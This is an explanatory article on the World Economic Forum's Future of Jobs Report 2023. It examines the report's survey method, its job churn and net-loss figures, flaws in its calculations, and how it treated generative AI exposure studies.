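# The World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report 2023: its forecasts of job loss, churn and skill change, and its treatment of generative AI

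## What the report forecast

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* forecast how jobs, occupations and skills would change between 2023 and 2027. The Forum asked 803 companies how they expected their own workforces to change, applied the answers to 673 million jobs, and published the results on 30 April 2023. It predicted a small fall in total employment and much larger numbers of jobs created and cut.

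The Forum is a not-for-profit foundation based in Geneva. Klaus Schwab, a German engineer, founded it in 1971, and its best-known event is the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, in the Swiss Alps. The Forum calls itself a "trusted platform for public-private cooperation" in *Who we are*. Its members are mostly very large companies. China Daily put a typical member's turnover above 5 billion US dollars in 2013. The World Economic Forum's *Financial statements* (2026) list memberships, partnerships and registrations among its sources of income.

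The Future of Jobs Report 2023 is the fourth in a series that the Forum began in 2016 and continued in 2018 and 2020. Earlier editions concentrated on technology. In the *Preface*, the Forum's managing director, Saadia Zahidi (2023), wrote that economic, geopolitical and environmental pressures were now compounding the effects of new technology. The Forum therefore widened the survey to cover the green transition, the state of the economy and supply chains. The 803 companies surveyed employed more than 11.3 million people, an average of about 14,000 each, across 27 industry clusters and 45 economies. Their chief executives, or the executives in charge of personnel and training, answered in late 2022 and early 2023. They estimated that 44 percent of workers' core skills would change within five years.

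### Net change and churn

Of the 673 million jobs, the World Economic Forum projected that employers would eliminate 83 million by 2027, or 12.3 percent, and would create 69 million new ones, equal to about 10.2 percent of the starting total. The Forum combined these two figures in two ways. Net change is jobs created minus jobs eliminated:

69 million − 83 million = −14 million, or about −2 percent of 673 million.

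Structural churn is jobs created plus jobs eliminated, divided by current jobs:

(69 million + 83 million) ÷ 673 million = 152 million ÷ 673 million ≈ 23 percent.

Churn in this sense excludes ordinary turnover. If a cashier resigns and the shop hires another, churn does not change because no job has been created or eliminated.

A net loss of 2 percent can go with churn of 23 percent. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 jobs, employers eliminate 123 jobs and create 102 others over five years. The net loss is only 21 jobs, but churn counts all 225 jobs eliminated or created. The 123 people whose jobs no longer exist may find that the new openings call for different skills or are in a different industry. If the employers had cut 21 jobs and created none, the net loss would have been the same, but churn would have been about 2 percent.

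The 23 percent figure is easy to misread because it combines jobs that existed in 2023 and would disappear (12.3 percent) with jobs that did not exist yet. *The future of jobs in the age of AI, sustainability and deglobalization* (2023), which the World Economic Forum published on the day of the report's release, said that "nearly a quarter of all jobs (23%) globally will change". "Globally" is also too strong, since the forecast covers 673 million jobs, about a fifth of the roughly 3.3 billion people in work worldwide. The Forum was more careful in the report itself, where it attached "a high degree of uncertainty" to the net loss of 14 million jobs.

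The Future of Jobs Report 2023 was, according to the World Economic Forum, the second in the series to forecast a net loss of jobs. The Forum said the losses would probably be concentrated in a recognisable set of occupations, so governments and companies could direct help to the people in them.

The Forum's forecasts of churn ranged from 16 percent in accommodation, food and leisure to 32 percent in media, entertainment and sports. The other sixteen industries in its chart fell between 19 and 29 percent, with government and information technology at the top of that range, financial services at 26 percent, health care at 22 percent, and manufacturing at 19 percent. The chart shows 25 percent for supply chains and transportation, but the accompanying text gives 29 percent. The Forum attributed the high figures in media, finance and information technology partly to technology. High churn does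 not necessarily mean that an industry will shrink, because the measure counts both new jobs and lost ones.

### Growing and shrinking occupations

The report forecast the fastest growth, 40 percent, for AI and machine learning specialists, followed by sustainability specialists, business intelligence analysts and information security analysts. These occupations are small, so their high growth rates add relatively few jobs. The 40 percent growth among AI specialists comes to 1 million jobs, which implies that about 2.5 million people were doing such work at the start. The Forum expected agricultural jobs to grow at a lower rate but increase by three times as many, mainly for operators of farm machinery.

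The table lists the World Economic Forum's percentages beside its job numbers. Dividing each job number by its percentage gives the rough size of that group in 2023.

| Occupations | Expected change, 2023–2027 | Change in jobs | Implied jobs in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning specialists | +40% | +1 million | 2.5 million |
| Information security analysts | +31% | +0.2 million | 0.6 million |
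| Data analysts, data engineers and related roles | +30 to 35% | +1.4 million | 4 to 5 million |
| Agricultural workers, especially equipment operators | +30% | +3 million | 10 million |
| Heavy truck and bus drivers | +12.5% | +2 million | 16 million |
| Vocational, university and higher education teachers | about +10% | +3 million | 30 million |
| Assembly and factory workers | −5% | −2 million | 40 million |
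| Record-keeping and administrative roles | −25 to −35% | −26 million | 75 to 105 million |

The report forecast a loss of 26 million jobs in record-keeping and administration, which is more than the net loss of 14 million across all occupations. Without those losses, the Forum's figures imply a net gain of about 12 million jobs. The forecast decline in total employment is therefore largely due to expected losses among clerks, cashiers and secretaries.

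Within this group, employers expected bank tellers, postal clerks, and cashiers and ticket clerks to decline fastest relative to their numbers. They expected the largest absolute losses among data entry clerks, administrative and executive secretaries, and accounting, bookkeeping and payroll clerks. Employers in most countries agreed that these jobs would decline but differed on how much. Those in Brazil expected 46 percent fewer data entry clerks, while those in Germany, the United States, Singapore and the United Kingdom expected around 25 percent fewer. By industry, the expected decline in face-to-face and record-keeping roles ranged from about 20 percent in retail to about 50 percent in information technology.

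Some of the Forum's numbers are inconsistent. It wrote that data entry clerks, secretaries and bookkeeping clerks make up over half of all expected job destruction, but the 26 million losses it forecast for a group that also includes cashiers are under a third of the 83 million total. The Forum may have meant over half of net losses in shrinking occupations, though it did not say so. For e-commerce, digital marketing and digital transformation specialists, the chapter on jobs gives an increase of 2 million, while the key findings give growth of about 4 million "digitally-enabled roles". The release-day article gave the gain in agriculture as 4 million instead of 3 million. These inconsistencies do not change the direction of the forecasts, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a million or two.

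Some of the churn occurs within occupations, because a post that one company adds and a post that another cuts both count. Almost as many employers expected to cut mechanics and machinery repairers as expected to hire more of them. Employers in Europe forecast growth of 8 percent, while those in South Asia forecast a decline of 9 percent. The expected increases were larger than the cuts, especially outside the G20 group of major economies, so the Forum forecast a net gain of 1.9 million jobs. More employers predicted decline than growth for construction labourers, but the Forum still forecast a net gain of 1 million jobs because the companies that planned to expand planned bigger changes. It expected most occupations in the sectors it covered to stay roughly the same size overall, with churn of 10 to 40 percent.

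In all four editions of the report, the Forum listed data analysts and AI specialists among the growing occupations, and data entry clerks, secretaries and bookkeepers among the declining ones. It interpreted this consistency as a sign of lasting restructuring driven by technology. That is reasonable, but employers can repeat an expectation for years without acting on it, so agreement between surveys is weaker evidence than employment records would be.

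### What employers blamed and credited

The Forum also asked employers about sixteen macrotrends, which are broad forces such as slow growth or ageing populations. Employers said whether they expected each one to transform their business by 2027, and whether it would create or displace jobs there. They most often expected transformation from new technology and wider digital access, at about 86 percent of companies each. Environmental, social and governance standards (rules by which companies measure and report their conduct) followed at 81 percent, then the rising cost of living at 75 percent and slower global growth at 73 percent.

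The answers about jobs came out in a different order. For each trend the World Economic Forum subtracted the share of companies that expected it to displace jobs from the share that expected it to create them. The most positive and most negative results, in percentage points, were:

| Macrotrend | Net share of companies expecting job creation |
|---|---|
| Investment in the green transition | +52.2 |
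| Broader use of environmental, social and governance standards | +51.4 |
| More local supply chains | +46.5 |
| Rising cost of living for consumers | −19.3 |
| Supply shortages and rising input costs | −23.7 |
| Slower global economic growth | −44.4 |

Adoption of new technologies ranked sixth among the job creators. More than half of companies thought it would add jobs, and about a fifth thought it would displace them. Employers were also optimistic about AI on balance. The Forum therefore wrote in its release-day article that employers saw the economy, not technology, as the biggest threat to jobs.

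That conclusion is sound for the number of employers worried about each threat, but not for the number of jobs affected. The percentages count a company that expects to lose ten posts to slow growth the same as one that expects to lose ten thousand, so nobody can use them to divide the 83 million eliminated jobs among causes. This is also why twelve of the sixteen trends could have a positive balance while the overall forecast was negative. The Forum attributed the largest block of losses in the study, 26 million clerical and administrative jobs, mainly to digitalisation and automation, even though more employers named the economy as a threat. It inferred this link to technology by comparing the answers about trends with the answers about occupations.

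The companies' pessimism about the economy makes sense given when they answered. Global inflation had reached 8.8 percent in 2022, up from 3.5 percent before the pandemic, and central banks were raising interest rates. The International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 2.9 percent for 2023, below the long-term average of 3.8 percent. Real wages had fallen by 0.9 percent in the first half of 2022, the first decline in fifteen years according to the United Nations' International Labour Organization.

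In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, unemployment was 4.9 percent in 2022, its lowest since 2001, and nearly three in ten European manufacturing and service firms said a lack of workers was holding back production. Many poorer countries had recovered more slowly from the pandemic. The World Economic Forum gave the example of South Africa, where unemployment had risen five percentage points to 30 percent. In Latin America, the share of companies expecting the economic trends to reduce jobs exceeded the share expecting them to create jobs by around 40 percentage points. In Europe and South Asia the gap was around 25 points. Employers in agriculture, manufacturing and supply chains were the most pessimistic, while those in care and government expected little effect.

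Three quarters of the companies expected high living costs and slow growth to keep reshaping their business over the following five years. It is hard to tell from their answers how much they were forecasting 2027 and how much they were describing the winter of 2022–2023.

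## How the employer survey produced the figures

The report's job totals combine a survey of companies with International Labour Organization (ILO) counts of how many people work in each occupation. Companies told the World Economic Forum how they expected the make-up of their own workforces to change by 2027. The Forum turned their answers into a percentage change for each occupation and multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation.

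### Who answered

The Future of Jobs Survey had 44 questions about business trends and technology, occupations, skills, and practices such as hiring and training. The World Economic Forum ran it online in twelve languages from November 2022 to February 2023. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT during that period.

The Forum distributed the questionnaire through its own network and regional partner organisations rather than drawing companies at random. It asked the partners to approach the largest national and multinational companies in their economies, judged by revenue or number of staff. It set a minimum of 100 employees because it considered its technology questions most relevant to larger employers. It then kept only the countries and industries with enough usable responses. The preface gives the number of economies as 45, but the appendix lists 46, which together produce 88 percent of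 the world's GDP.

Recruiting in this way favours companies with ties to the Forum or its partners. Executives willing to answer 44 questions about the future of work may also be keener on new technology than their peers, though this is an inference and is hard to check because the Forum's description of its method includes no response rate.

Each company gave one set of answers but could assign itself to up to ten economies and three industries. Half operated in more than one economy. A multinational with offices in Brazil and Germany could therefore contribute the same forecast to both countries' results, which probably makes countries look more alike than they are.

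The World Economic Forum said that small enterprises, the public sector and informal work were out of scope, but it still listed "Government and Public Sector" as one of its 27 industry clusters and published a churn forecast for that cluster.

### From answers to percentages

The Forum gave companies a list of occupations adapted from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's classification of jobs. Each company could choose up to 18 occupations and sort them into six groups of up to three. Three groups were for occupations that employ a large part of the workforce, and three were for specialised or strategic occupations that employ few people but are crucial to the company. Each set of three had one group for occupations with a stable outlook, one for growing occupations and one for shrinking ones. The company then estimated each group's share of its workforce at the time of the survey and in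 2027.

For each occupation, the World Economic Forum combined the answers of all the companies that had named it:

Net change = sum of (share in 2027 − share in 2023) ÷ sum of shares in 2023

Churn = sum of |share in 2027 − share in 2023| ÷ sum of shares in 2023

The vertical bars mean that a fall counts as a positive number. The sums before the division sign include only companies that expected the occupation to grow or shrink. The sums after it also include companies that called it stable, which pulls both results towards zero. If a company called an occupation stable but gave slightly different shares for the two years, the Forum ignored the difference.

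Here is an invented example with three companies that all employ clerks:

| Company | Clerks' share of workforce, 2023 | Clerks' share, 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shrinking) | 10% | 6% | −4 |
| B (growing) | 6% | 7% | +1 |
| C (stable) | 4% | 4% | 0 |

The 2023 shares add up to 20. Company A's cut of 4 eliminates 20 percent of clerks' jobs, and Company B's increase of 1 creates new jobs equal to 5 percent. The net change is the increase minus the cut, or −15 percent, and churn is the two added together, or 25 percent. If there are 40 million clerks in the ILO's data, employers create 2 million jobs and eliminate 8 million, for a net loss of 6 million.

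### From percentages to jobs

The ILO's occupational categories were broader than the World Economic Forum's, so several occupations on the Forum's list could fall within one ILO category. In those cases the Forum divided the category's workers among the occupations in proportion to how often companies had selected each one. For example, if an ILO category contained 10 million people, and companies selected data entry clerks 70 times and another kind of clerk 30 times, the Forum would estimate that there were 7 million data entry clerks and 3 million of the other kind.

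How often companies select an occupation is a weak guide to how many people work in it. Executives may name data entry clerks because they plan to cut them, and AI specialists because they plan to hire them, even if they employ few of either. If so, the Forum has overestimated the size of the occupations where companies expect the most change, and therefore the number of jobs gained and lost. The 2.5 million AI specialists implied by its forecast may be an overestimate for this reason.

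The table sets the 673 million jobs beside larger counts of workers:

| Group | Number of people | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees to whom the Forum applied its forecasts | 673 million | 20% |
| Employees in the ILO data with a detailed breakdown by occupation | 820 million | 25% |
| All employees worldwide (ILO estimate) | 1.74 billion | 53% |
| All workers, formal and informal (ILO estimate) | 3.28 billion | 100% |

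The Forum left out 147 million of the 820 million employees because too few companies had given forecasts for those employees' occupations. It used figures for employees rather than all workers because the companies in its survey employ people formally.

The Forum could not include workers from several large economies, among them China, India and Indonesia, in the job totals. Companies operating in these countries did answer the survey, however, and their answers influenced the percentages. For example, a company's forecast for its clerks in India helped set the percentage the Forum applied to clerks in other countries.

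The limits on scope also apply more clearly to the survey than to the job totals. Counts of employees by occupation normally include staff of small businesses and public bodies, and the World Economic Forum did not say it removed them. A secretary in a town hall or a four-person dental practice is therefore probably among the 673 million, even though the forecast for her occupation comes from large companies.

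The Forum declined to extend its forecast to all 1.74 billion employees because that would require "unfounded assumptions regarding the structure of labour markets", but said readers could use the larger totals to make their own rough estimates. Scaling up the net loss of 14 million in this way gives about 36 million. This estimate is reliable only if clerks, drivers and farm workers make up the same share of employees in China and India as in the countries covered, which is unlikely.

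### Weaknesses in the calculation

The Forum's formulas add up percentages from different companies, and its description of them does not mention weighting by company size, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose that company A in the example above has 200 employees, company B has 200,000 and company C has 2,000, and that these totals stay the same. Company A cuts 8 clerks and company B adds 2,000. Together, the three companies then have about 16 percent more clerks, but the formula still gives a fall of 15 percent.

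The calculation may also leave out a company's overall growth or decline. If a company with 1,000 employees, 100 of them clerks, grows to 1,100 employees and keeps all its clerks, their share falls from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. The formula then gives a net change of −9 percent for clerks, although none of them has lost a job. If a recession led a company to cut every occupation by a tenth, the shares would stay the same and the formula would give no change. The World Economic Forum did not describe any correction for this. The job totals may therefore largely miss the effect of slow economic growth, which companies considered the biggest threat to jobs.

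The net loss of 14 million jobs seems to have arisen when the Forum later multiplied the percentages by the ILO's counts, because the shrinking clerical occupations employ so many people. It is not a sum of companies' plans to employ fewer people, since a smaller share for clerks within any one company has to mean a larger share for other occupations.

The previous edition shows how much the conversion from shares to jobs can matter. In *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, companies expected shrinking occupations to fall from 15.4 to 9 percent of their workforces, a drop of 6.4 points, and emerging occupations to rise from 7.8 to 13.5 percent, a gain of only 5.7 points. Yet the World Economic Forum estimated from these figures that 85 million jobs might disappear and 97 million might emerge, a net gain of 12 million.

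Grouping occupations is another source of error. Companies gave a workforce share for each group, not each occupation in it. If a company put data entry clerks, secretaries and payroll clerks in one group and expected the group to shrink by a third, all three would seem to get the same forecast. This may be one reason the expected declines for these occupations are so similar, at 25 to 35 percent.

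The limit of three occupations per group could also inflate churn. A large company employs people in dozens of occupations, and executives are more likely to think of those changing quickly. An occupation that is shrinking slowly may be left out, and a company could list only six of its stable ones.

The Forum gave no margin of error for its job totals. It published results for an occupation only when they met "statistical criteria", which it did not specify. A conventional margin of error would cover only chance differences between random samples, and this sample was not random. The net loss is small enough for modest errors to matter. If the true number of new jobs were a fifth higher than the Forum's 69 million, the loss would disappear.

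The definition of churn also allows a firmer check of the World Economic Forum's doubtful claim that data entry clerks, secretaries and bookkeeping clerks account for over half of job destruction. The loss of 26 million clerical jobs is a net figure, so employers could eliminate more than that while creating new ones. But the share of jobs eliminated cannot exceed churn, which the Forum put at 35 percent for secretaries and 29 percent for bookkeeping clerks. Even if employers eliminated 35 percent of the group's jobs, and the group numbered 105 million, the highest estimate, the loss would be 37 million, less than half of the 83 million jobs forecast to be eliminated overall. The claim could be true only if churn among data entry clerks were far higher than 35 percent.

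Andy Oram (2018) objected that the Forum's 2018 edition studied only a narrow range of the workforce. In *The future of work goes beyond the predictions of the World Economic Forum*, written for the technology publisher O'Reilly, he blamed the report's limitations on self-imposed constraints. The Forum surveyed more industries and countries in 2023, but his objection still applies because the survey excluded small firms and informal workers.

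The Indian business school Praxis argued in *Optimism Bias in the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs 2025 Report* that the Forum's forecasts may neglect how hard it is for displaced workers to retrain and change jobs. The charge of optimism fits the 2023 total less well, since that was a net loss. The point about retraining still holds, because the Forum's formulas count jobs and do not track what happens to the people who lose them.

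The World Economic Forum acknowledged much of this. It called its total "not holistic" and cautioned against treating conclusions from the 673 million jobs as comprehensive. It also advised caution about the forecasts for teachers and agricultural workers, because its sample included too few of the organisations that employ them. Each group was expected to gain 3 million jobs, among the largest gains in the report. The Forum's caveats mostly concern people missing from its data. It did not discuss the lack of weighting or the treatment of company growth, which affect the forecasts for the people included.

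### The 44 percent skills figure

The estimate that 44 percent of workers' core skills would change by 2027 came from the survey and did not depend on the ILO's data. The Forum asked companies what proportion of the core skills their workforce needed would "remain the same". The World Economic Forum's *User Guide* (2023) calls the average answer "skill stability". It was 56 percent, which leaves the 44 percent expected to change. As with the job forecasts, the Forum did not mention weighting the answers by company size.

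The Forum's question didn't define what it means for a skill to change. A worker might need more of the skill, need to learn a newer version of it, or stop needing it. Other answers suggest that companies mostly had rising requirements in mind. The Forum also asked how the importance of 26 general skills, such as analytical thinking and quality control, would change in occupations with a stable outlook. For every skill, more companies expected an increase than a decrease. The difference was smallest, at about 15 percentage points, for manual dexterity, endurance and precision.

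The 44 percent figure is therefore a share of skills, and does not mean that 44 percent of workers will become unqualified or lose their jobs. The average would be the same if every worker had to renew 44 percent of their skills, or if 44 percent of workers had to renew all of theirs and the rest none, though the two cases would call for very different training.

The Forum compared the result with those of its earlier surveys:

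| Edition | Core skills expected to change, according to the 2023 report |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 35% |
| 2018 | 42% |
| 2020 | 57% |
| 2023 | 44% |

The Future of Jobs Report 2023 attributed the high figure for 2020, 57 percent, to the disruption of the COVID-19 pandemic and described the 2023 figure as a stabilisation. But the 57 percent does not match the 2020 edition. Its executive summary gave 40 percent for workers who would stay in their roles, and its introduction gave 44 percent for employees in general. Its industry figures included 39 percent in energy, 41 percent in education and 44 percent in financial services.

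The Forum probably swapped the changing and unchanged shares for 2020 by mistake. If 57 percent of skills were expected to stay the same, 43 percent were expected to change, which fits the figures published at the time. Such a mistake would be easy to make because the Forum asked in 2020 what proportion of skills "will be different" and in 2023 what proportion would stay the same. The Forum may instead have recalculated the 2020 result on another basis without explaining how. If it did swap the shares, the series for expected skill change runs 35, 42, 43 and 44 percent, a slow rise since 2018 with no pandemic peak or later stabilisation.

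The World Economic Forum reported that six in ten workers would need training before 2027 and that only half had access to adequate training in 2023. The 2020 edition had put the share of employees who would need reskilling by 2025 at 50 percent. Training had not kept up with this growing need. Companies estimated in 2023 that 41 percent of their workers had completed training that closed a skills gap, compared with 42 percent three years earlier.

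## How the report treated generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, became widely known while the Forum was running its survey, from November 2022 to February 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had a million users after a week and 100 million monthly users by January, according to the Forum's *Jobs of Tomorrow Large Language Models and Jobs* (2023). OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023, after the survey had closed. The Forum published its report at the end of April.

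Some executives therefore answered before ChatGPT existed, and others after it had become famous. The Forum pooled all four months of answers, so readers cannot tell whether later respondents expected more from AI. The Forum's staff had more time to react to ChatGPT. They were still consulting websites for the report on 17 March, and they added remarks on generative AI, which the survey had not asked about.

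### What employers said about AI

The published results cover 28 technologies, from cloud computing to satellite services, but not generative AI. The nearest entries are "artificial intelligence", which 74.9 percent of companies said they were likely to adopt by 2027, and "text, image, and voice processing", at 61.8 percent. Both categories are much broader than generative AI. A bank that detects fraud with machine learning, or a call centre that transcribes speech, could have said yes to either without any interest in ChatGPT. The World Economic Forum noted that AI had also ranked near the top in earlier editions, so its high rank in 2023 is not evidence that companies were reacting to ChatGPT.

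Expected adoption of AI ranged from 55 percent of companies in accommodation, food and leisure to 88 percent in information technology. For text, image and voice processing, the range was wider, from 42 percent in real estate to 87 percent in media, entertainment and sports.

The job forecasts contain no separate estimate for generative AI because companies did not divide the workforce changes they expected by cause. An executive who thought ChatGPT would replace clerks and one who planned to close branches could have given the same answer, a lower share for clerks.

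Half of the companies expected AI to create jobs and a quarter expected it to lead to job losses, a balance of 25 percentage points in favour of creation. As with the macrotrends, the balance compares shares of companies, not numbers of jobs. If 50 out of 100 companies each added 10 jobs because of AI, 25 each cut 40, and the rest changed nothing, the balance would still be 25 points, but the companies would have added 500 jobs and cut 1,000. Companies also answered only for themselves. A software firm may hire people to build an AI tool that leads its customers to cut staff, and the survey did not reach those customers if they are small firms.

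In its conclusion, the World Economic Forum said that respondents had identified generative AI and the green transition as "some of the largest drivers of future job creation". The survey does not support the claim about generative AI. The Forum had no answers specifically about generative AI, and the balance for AI in general was well below the 58 points of the highest-scoring technology, with more than twenty of the 28 technologies scoring higher than AI.

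The companies' training plans are better evidence that they took AI seriously. They ranked "AI and big data" fifteenth among core skills in 2023 but third among their training priorities up to 2027, and 42 percent of them planned to train workers in it.

### A lower forecast for automation

The Forum also asked companies what share of their tasks machines performed, a measure it calls the human-machine frontier. The average answer was 34 percent, up from 33 percent in 2020. That year, companies expected the share to reach 47 percent by 2025. In 2023, as generative AI was arriving, they expected it to reach 42 percent by 2027. The five-year increase they expected had therefore fallen from 14 percentage points to 8.

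The lower forecast was reasonable given what companies had experienced. They had made the earlier one during the COVID-19 lockdowns, when expectations of automation were high, and the share of tasks automated had barely moved since. But past progress was a poor guide to the effects of generative AI, which most of them had only just encountered. The Forum acknowledged that it remained to be seen how the technology would change the tasks open to automation by 2027.

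The average also does not show that companies had become less likely to expect automation of physical work and more likely to expect it in reasoning, communicating and coordinating. They expected machines to perform 35 percent of reasoning and decision-making by 2027, about 9 points more than in 2023, and 65 percent of information and data processing.

These percentages are impressions, since few companies count their tasks and it is unclear how they would. Payroll software that pays 5,000 people could be performing one task or 5,000. A one-point difference between two surveys of different companies means very little, but the Forum offered an explanation for it. In the PDF of the report, the Forum wrote that the small rise possibly reflected a view that machines had helped people do their work instead of taking it over. In the web version, it treated the rise as a sign that this had actually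 happened. The automation share cannot show whether it had, because it records only whether a person or a machine performs a task, not how much help the person gets.

### The study behind the remarks on generative AI

The Forum relied almost entirely on one preprint, a paper released before peer review, for its remarks on generative AI. It cited the preprint in six endnotes (33, 45, 48, 49, 51 and 52). Its only other source on how generative AI would affect jobs was a *Harvard Business Review* article about customer service.

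The preprint appeared in March 2023. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated how much of the work in US jobs could be affected by large language models, the kind of AI that underlies ChatGPT. Three of the four authors were affiliated with OpenAI. They started from 19,265 tasks in O*NET, the same US classification of jobs that the Forum adapted for its survey. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. Each task received one of three ratings:

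- not exposed, if a model would save little time or make the result worse;
- directly exposed, if a chatbot like ChatGPT could halve the time by itself;
- exposed with software, if halving the time would require additional tools built on the model.

Human raters and GPT-4 both applied these definitions. The human raters were the authors themselves and contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. The authors then calculated three measures of exposure for each occupation:

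Low = share of tasks directly exposed

Middle = share directly exposed + ½ × share exposed with software

High = share directly exposed + share exposed with software

For example, take an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed, four are exposed with software and four are not exposed. Its exposure is 20 percent on the low measure, 40 percent on the middle one and 60 percent on the high one. The choice of measure makes a large difference to the results:

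| Measure | Share of tasks exposed, human raters | Share of tasks exposed, GPT-4 | US workers with at least about half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 14% | 3% |
| Middle | 31% | 35% | 19% |
| High | 47% | 56% | up to 49% |

On the middle measure, 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast when companies would adopt the technology, and they said their measure did not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

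The estimate of direct exposure is less reliable than the raters' agreement suggests. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on about 81 percent of tasks, but each marked only about 15 percent as directly exposed. Two raters who marked that many tasks at random would agree about 75 percent of the time, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22. Agreement was much better on the high measure, at 82 percent compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The authors acknowledged that their human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations.

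The Forum presented these estimates of time saved as estimates of automation. It reported "claims that 19% of the workforce could have over 50% of their tasks automated". The study's 19 percent refers to US workers, and to tasks they could do in half the time. A lawyer who drafts a contract in one hour instead of two has an exposed task, but still drafts the contract. The figure also assumes software that in many cases did not yet exist. For language models alone, the human raters estimated 3 percent.

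The Forum also wrote that "some recent studies" had found that language models "can already automate 15% of tasks", and that additional applications might raise this to 50 percent. It cited only this one study, which again found that people could do 15 percent of tasks much faster with the models. That share has probably risen since, because the study's raters counted image handling as additional software and ordinary chatbots now have it built in.

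The World Economic Forum corrected itself in the next chapter, noting that the study did not separate augmented tasks from automated ones, but it left the earlier sentences unchanged. It also relied on the study when it said that generative AI would affect farm and factory workers less. That matches the low exposure the study found in agriculture and manufacturing, though the study assessed language models and not robots.

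The jobs the Forum expected to shrink also differ from those the study found most exposed to generative AI. Exposure tended to rise with pay and with the preparation a job requires. On the study's middle measure, 34.5 percent of workers in the fourth of five levels of preparation had more than half their tasks exposed, compared with none in the lowest level. The Forum expected the biggest losses among clerks, cashiers and secretaries, whose jobs mostly require less preparation than the fourth level. The forecast and the study could both be right, since exposed workers may become more productive without losing their jobs.

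### Later estimates of exposure

In September 2023 the Forum published its own study of language models, *Jobs of Tomorrow*, written with the consulting firm Accenture. It covered more than 19,000 tasks in 867 US occupations and tried to separate those a model could take over from those people would continue to do with a model's help, a distinction Eloundou and colleagues had not made. It sorted the remaining tasks into those that models would barely affect and those that do not involve language. It estimated that language tasks take up 62 percent of working time.

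Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks had the largest share of time open to automation, at 81 percent, followed by management analysts at 70 percent and telemarketers at 68 percent. Insurance underwriters had the largest share open to augmentation, at 100 percent, followed by biomedical engineers at 84 percent and mathematicians at 80 percent. Career counsellors and clergy spent 84 percent of their time on tasks that models would barely affect. The figure for paralegals was 83 percent, which is surprising because their work involves reading and drafting documents.

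The World Economic Forum pointed out that employers had expected declines in many of the occupations most open to automation, including bank tellers, data entry clerks and secretaries. This overlap is weak evidence that employers had foreseen the effects of generative AI, because they had been predicting declines in data entry clerks and secretaries since 2016, years before ChatGPT. The Forum also said that employers expected jobs with high potential for augmentation to grow, and gave data analysts as an example. Insurance underwriters also have high potential for augmentation, but employers in the 2023 survey expected their numbers to fall.

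The International Labour Organization has since produced estimates for the whole world. In *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) revised an index the ILO first published in 2023. They used nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments, according to Harrington's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. Their sources included Polish labour data and surveys of workers, which partly answers the objection Eloundou and colleagues raised about their own raters.

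The ILO's main result was that one in four jobs worldwide has some exposure to generative AI. Its *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* called transformation, not replacement, the most likely outcome. Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, reported that only 3.3 percent of workers are in the highest of the index's four levels of exposure. That is still around 110 million people. Clerical workers are among the most exposed, so on this point the ILO's results are closer to the Forum's forecast than Eloundou and colleagues' results are. The ILO's 25 percent and the earlier study's 19 percent are not comparable, because the ILO graded occupations by how far AI could automate their tasks, while the earlier study measured time saved.

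Exposure is also higher in richer countries. Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*, a summary of the ILO study, puts it at 11 percent of employment in low-income countries and 34 percent in rich ones. The Forum's total of 673 million jobs leaves out informal workers, who are most common in poorer countries, so those jobs are probably more exposed to generative AI than the world's jobs as a whole.

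### Whether AI explains the 14 million lost jobs

Headlines that blamed AI for the net loss of 14 million jobs went further than the Forum, which gave no figure for AI's share. More employers named the economy as a threat to jobs than named AI. The Forum attributed most of the clerical losses to digitalisation and automation, but those terms also cover online banking, self-service checkouts and ordinary payroll software.

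In the report's preface, Zahidi mentioned "the coming of age of generative artificial intelligence" as one example of the technological breakthroughs changing work, but she did not link it to the number of jobs lost. When the Forum released its September study, she said that generative AI would affect labour markets significantly, but that the effects would differ greatly between roles. In the same release, the World Economic Forum (2023) attributed the expected change in jobs to the combined effect of technology, the green transition and the geoeconomic outlook.

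Three months later the Forum made much the same mistake as the headlines. In the summary of its December 2023 guide for businesses, it said that employers expected 23 percent of jobs to change because of rapid technological advances, "particularly in generative AI technologies". The guide's introduction lists the green transition and the state of the economy as causes too. It also puts the share of companies expected to adopt technologies "that include generative AI" at three in four. That figure appears to be the 75 percent from the 2023 survey, in which companies had answered about artificial intelligence in general.

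## How the forecasts compare with later surveys and employment records

The forecasts run to 2027, so in December 2026 it is too early for a final judgment. Even then, world employment would be a poor test, because the expected net loss of 14 million jobs equals about 0.4 percent of the world's 3.28 billion workers, and population growth could easily hide a loss that small. Global unemployment was 4.9 percent when the Forum prepared its next edition, the lowest rate since 1991, according to FM magazine's *The future of jobs*. The rate had fallen in middle-income countries and risen in low-income ones. These figures are compatible with either a small gain or a small loss among the 673 million jobs.

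The separate figures for jobs created and eliminated are also hard to check. Statistical offices publish how many people work in an occupation, so their figures show only the net change. If one bank cuts 100 tellers and another adds 60, the official count falls by 40. The closest test is therefore the percentage change in particular occupations, especially clerical ones, where the Forum expected falls of 25 to 35 percent. Changes that large should eventually show up even in imperfect statistics.

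### From a forecast loss to a forecast gain

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) forecast that employers would create 170 million jobs by 2030 and eliminate 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. The 2023 report, published less than two years earlier, had forecast a net loss. Expected churn barely changed, from 23 percent in the 2023 report to 22 percent.

| Edition | Forecast period | Jobs created | Jobs eliminated | Net change |
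|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–2020 | 2 million | 7.1 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2020–2025 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2025–2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |

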